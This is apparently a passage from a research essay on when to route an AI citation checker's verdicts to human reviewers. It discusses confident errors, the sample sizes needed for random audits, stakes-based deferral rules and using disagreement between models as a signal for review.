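Citation checking resembles the DeepMind task in the ways that favour escalation. It has two or three possible verdicts, and a developer can train a checker and set a threshold specifically for citations. The failures on deception and puzzles are therefore weak evidence against escalating uncertain citations to people.

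Neither of the later experiments involved judging whether a passage supports a claim, though. Xu's questions about long stories are the most similar in one respect, because everyone had the relevant text. The model scored 80.6% and people 61.1%, and no escalation rule did better than the model alone. Cited passages are usually much shorter than stories, which should make them easier for people but also for the checker.

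The TREC 2024 comparison allows a rough estimate for citations themselves. GPT-4o and the raters who worked from scratch disagreed on 44% of pairs. The independent judge sided with the raters in 31% of those disagreements and with GPT-4o in 51%. If the judge was always right, the raters would have corrected GPT-4o on about 14% of all pairs (the opportunity) and wrongly overruled it on about 22% (the risk). A perfect router would then have gained about 14 points, a large gain. But GPT-4o is an old model, and the judge was one fairly generous reader. GPT-4o also gave only a label, so nobody knows whether its confidence would have picked out the right pairs.

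Newer checkers make fewer errors for people to correct. If a checker is wrong on 5% of claims, people can correct at most that 5%. Measuring how often they would do so takes three sets of verdicts: the checker's, those of ordinary raters, and those of careful readers, which serve as the standard. Most studies of citation checkers treat the ordinary raters' verdicts as correct, so they can't detect cases where escalating a claim to a person would replace a correct verdict with a wrong one.

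### Confident errors

Escalation can't correct confident errors, which made up more than half of the model's errors in the DeepMind experiment.

The share of errors made with high confidence depends heavily on the checker. *JEV-as-a-Judge* compared JEV, a judging model that gives a probability for each label, with OpenAI's GPT-6 on choosing the better of two answers. Between 12% and 21% of JEV's errors had a confidence of at least 0.9, compared with 25% to 41% of GPT-6's. If only cases below 0.9 went to people, they would never see those errors. Two checkers with the same accuracy can therefore differ a lot in how many of their errors reach people.

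Confidence based on repeated answers, which the DeepMind model used, is misleading when a model makes the same mistake every time, because the model then looks certain. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, studied this with hard multiple-choice science questions, which 53 people put to OpenAI models 50 times each. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and in 48% of those cases the answer was wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was slightly more accurate and less consistent, and 36% of its highly consistent answers were wrong. These models are old and the questions were much harder than most citations, so the rates don't carry over, but asking a checker again still can't reveal a mistake that it makes every time.

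Shi's team found the same problem in a task where the model decides whether a household robot should carry out an instruction. In 39 cases, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times to an unsafe instruction that people judged correctly. Unanimous answers get the highest possible confidence score, so any threshold that sent these cases to people would also send every other unanimous answer.

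### Random audits

A developer can look for confident errors by having people check a random sample of the claims that the checker passed. If a share *q* of the passes are wrong, and auditors always recognise an error, the chance that *n* audits find at least one is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

With *q* = 1% and *n* = 300, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. One person could do the 300 checks in 12 hours at 25 checks an hour, the pace of the raters in the first DeepMind round.

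Auditors also miss some errors. If they recognise an error with probability *d*, the formula becomes $1-(1-dq)^n$. With *d* = 60%, 300 audits have only about an 84% chance of finding at least one error. The table gives the number of audits needed for a 95% chance.

| Share of passes that are wrong | Auditor recognises every error | Auditor recognises 60% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 99 |
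| 1% | 299 | 498 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,992 |

If a perfect auditor finds no errors in 300 audits, the error rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%. If the auditor recognises only 60% of errors, the rate could be about 1.7%.

If a checker passes 10,000 claims and 100 are unsupported, 300 audits will find about three and miss the other 97. Those three can still show what kind of claim the checker gets wrong, so the developer can search for similar ones or have people check claims of that kind.

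Auditor quality matters more when auditing confident claims than in escalation, because the checker is usually right on confident claims. In the DeepMind experiment, the model was wrong on 7.6% of the confident sentences and the raters' majority on 17.8%. In an audit of 300 such sentences, the model would have made about 23 errors and the raters about 53. Many of the model's apparent errors would have been the raters' mistakes, so a careful reader would have had to check each one.

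The advantage of a random audit is that no model chooses the cases. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes a way to estimate an average from several models' verdicts and random human audits, with error margins that stay valid however often a developer looks at the results. The margins held in one test where every judging model failed on the same 8% or so of items, and in another where the correlation between the models' errors was about 0.82. They held because their validity depends on the random audits. Better judging models only reduce the number of human labels needed.

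*Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) reports a real audit of this kind, for a system that analyses brain scans. The researchers rechecked a random 20% of the automatic verdicts, including 245 on how well evidence supported the system's output. They confirmed 234 of these. The other 11 were one step too strict or too lenient, and none confused supported with unsupported. This is encouraging, but a serious error rate as high as 1.2% could still produce a sample of 245 with no serious errors. The researchers also judged each item against the recorded verdict, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

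### Escalating by stakes

Human review is more valuable for a claim about a drug dose than for one about a film's release date. Suppose the checker's verdict is wrong with probability *r*, a wrong verdict costs *L*, and a review costs *c*. If reviewers never made mistakes, a review would be worthwhile whenever *rL* > *c*. If a review costs $2 and a wrong verdict costs $40, a person should review the claim when the checker's confidence is below 95%. If a wrong verdict costs $2,000, the threshold rises to 99.9%.

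*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) adds the cost of reviewers' own mistakes. In a simple version, if the reviewer is wrong with probability *e* and has the final word, a review is worthwhile only if

$$(r-e)L > c.$$

Escalating a claim to a human reviewer isn't justified, however high the stakes, if the reviewer is wrong more often than the checker on that claim. Higher stakes only make the extra errors more harmful. For example, if a checker is wrong on 2% of its confident verdicts, those verdicts shouldn't go to a rater who would be wrong on 10% of them.

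For a high-stakes claim, however, a developer can keep the checker and require both it and the reviewer to accept the claim, as with a panel of checkers. Even a reviewer who is less accurate than the checker can then reduce false passes, and the extra false alarms may be acceptable for a few important claims.

Costs are also hard to estimate. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) applies a similar rule to content moderation. It calculates the cost of review from reviewers' time and pay, and the cost of an error from the business the company would lose if customers left. The harm from an unsupported citation depends on what a reader does with it, which the developer may never learn.

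There is little evidence so far on how much it helps in practice to consider stakes as well as the chance of error when choosing what to review. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that the choice should depend on the chance of an error, its impact, whether a reviewer could act on it, and the cost of review. When people could review 20% of outputs, ranking by all four factors left almost the same exposure to wrong answers as ranking by the chance of error alone. Using all four did better on a second measure, but that result depends on the benchmark's assumptions about which types of error a reviewer can act on.

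### Escalating by type or by disagreement

A developer could also send people the types of case they are good at. Xu's team noticed that people tended to catch simple factual errors and emotional manipulation, while the model was better at long chains of facts and technical threats. Shi's team turned these patterns into instructions for a model that read each question and chose who should answer it. Averaged over the eight sets of tasks, this approach did about one point worse than using the AI alone. Rules like these may need evidence from the exact task, which for a citation checker would be a record of the citations where people had corrected it.

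Disagreement between two models has better support as a trigger. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had one model answer a question and measured how much probability a second model gave the words of the answer. If the first model confidently writes that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, a second model that favors "1941" will give "1942" a low probability. On a broad set of multiple-choice questions, this score had an average AUROC of 0.73 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. The second model didn't have to be stronger than the first.

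All of the models were small (at most 8 billion parameters). The method also worked less well on a task closer to citation checking, in which the models had a passage to read. For three of the four pairs of models in the main results on that task, the first model's own uncertainty was a better guide than the method. Two models may disagree less when they both have the same passage to read.

For citations, the simplest version is to run two checkers and have a person review the claims on which they differ. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) gives an example from software translation. The researchers tried a second model only to save money, but its disagreement with the first on one piece of code exposed an error that nobody had noticed. This method can leave people with many claims to review, though, since Kohli's panel of nine judges split on about two-thirds of its cases.

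Comparing two checkers also misses any error that both make. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that a specialised judging model and general language models were often wrong on the same cases. A developer who escalates every disagreement therefore still needs to audit a random sample of the claims the checkers agree on.
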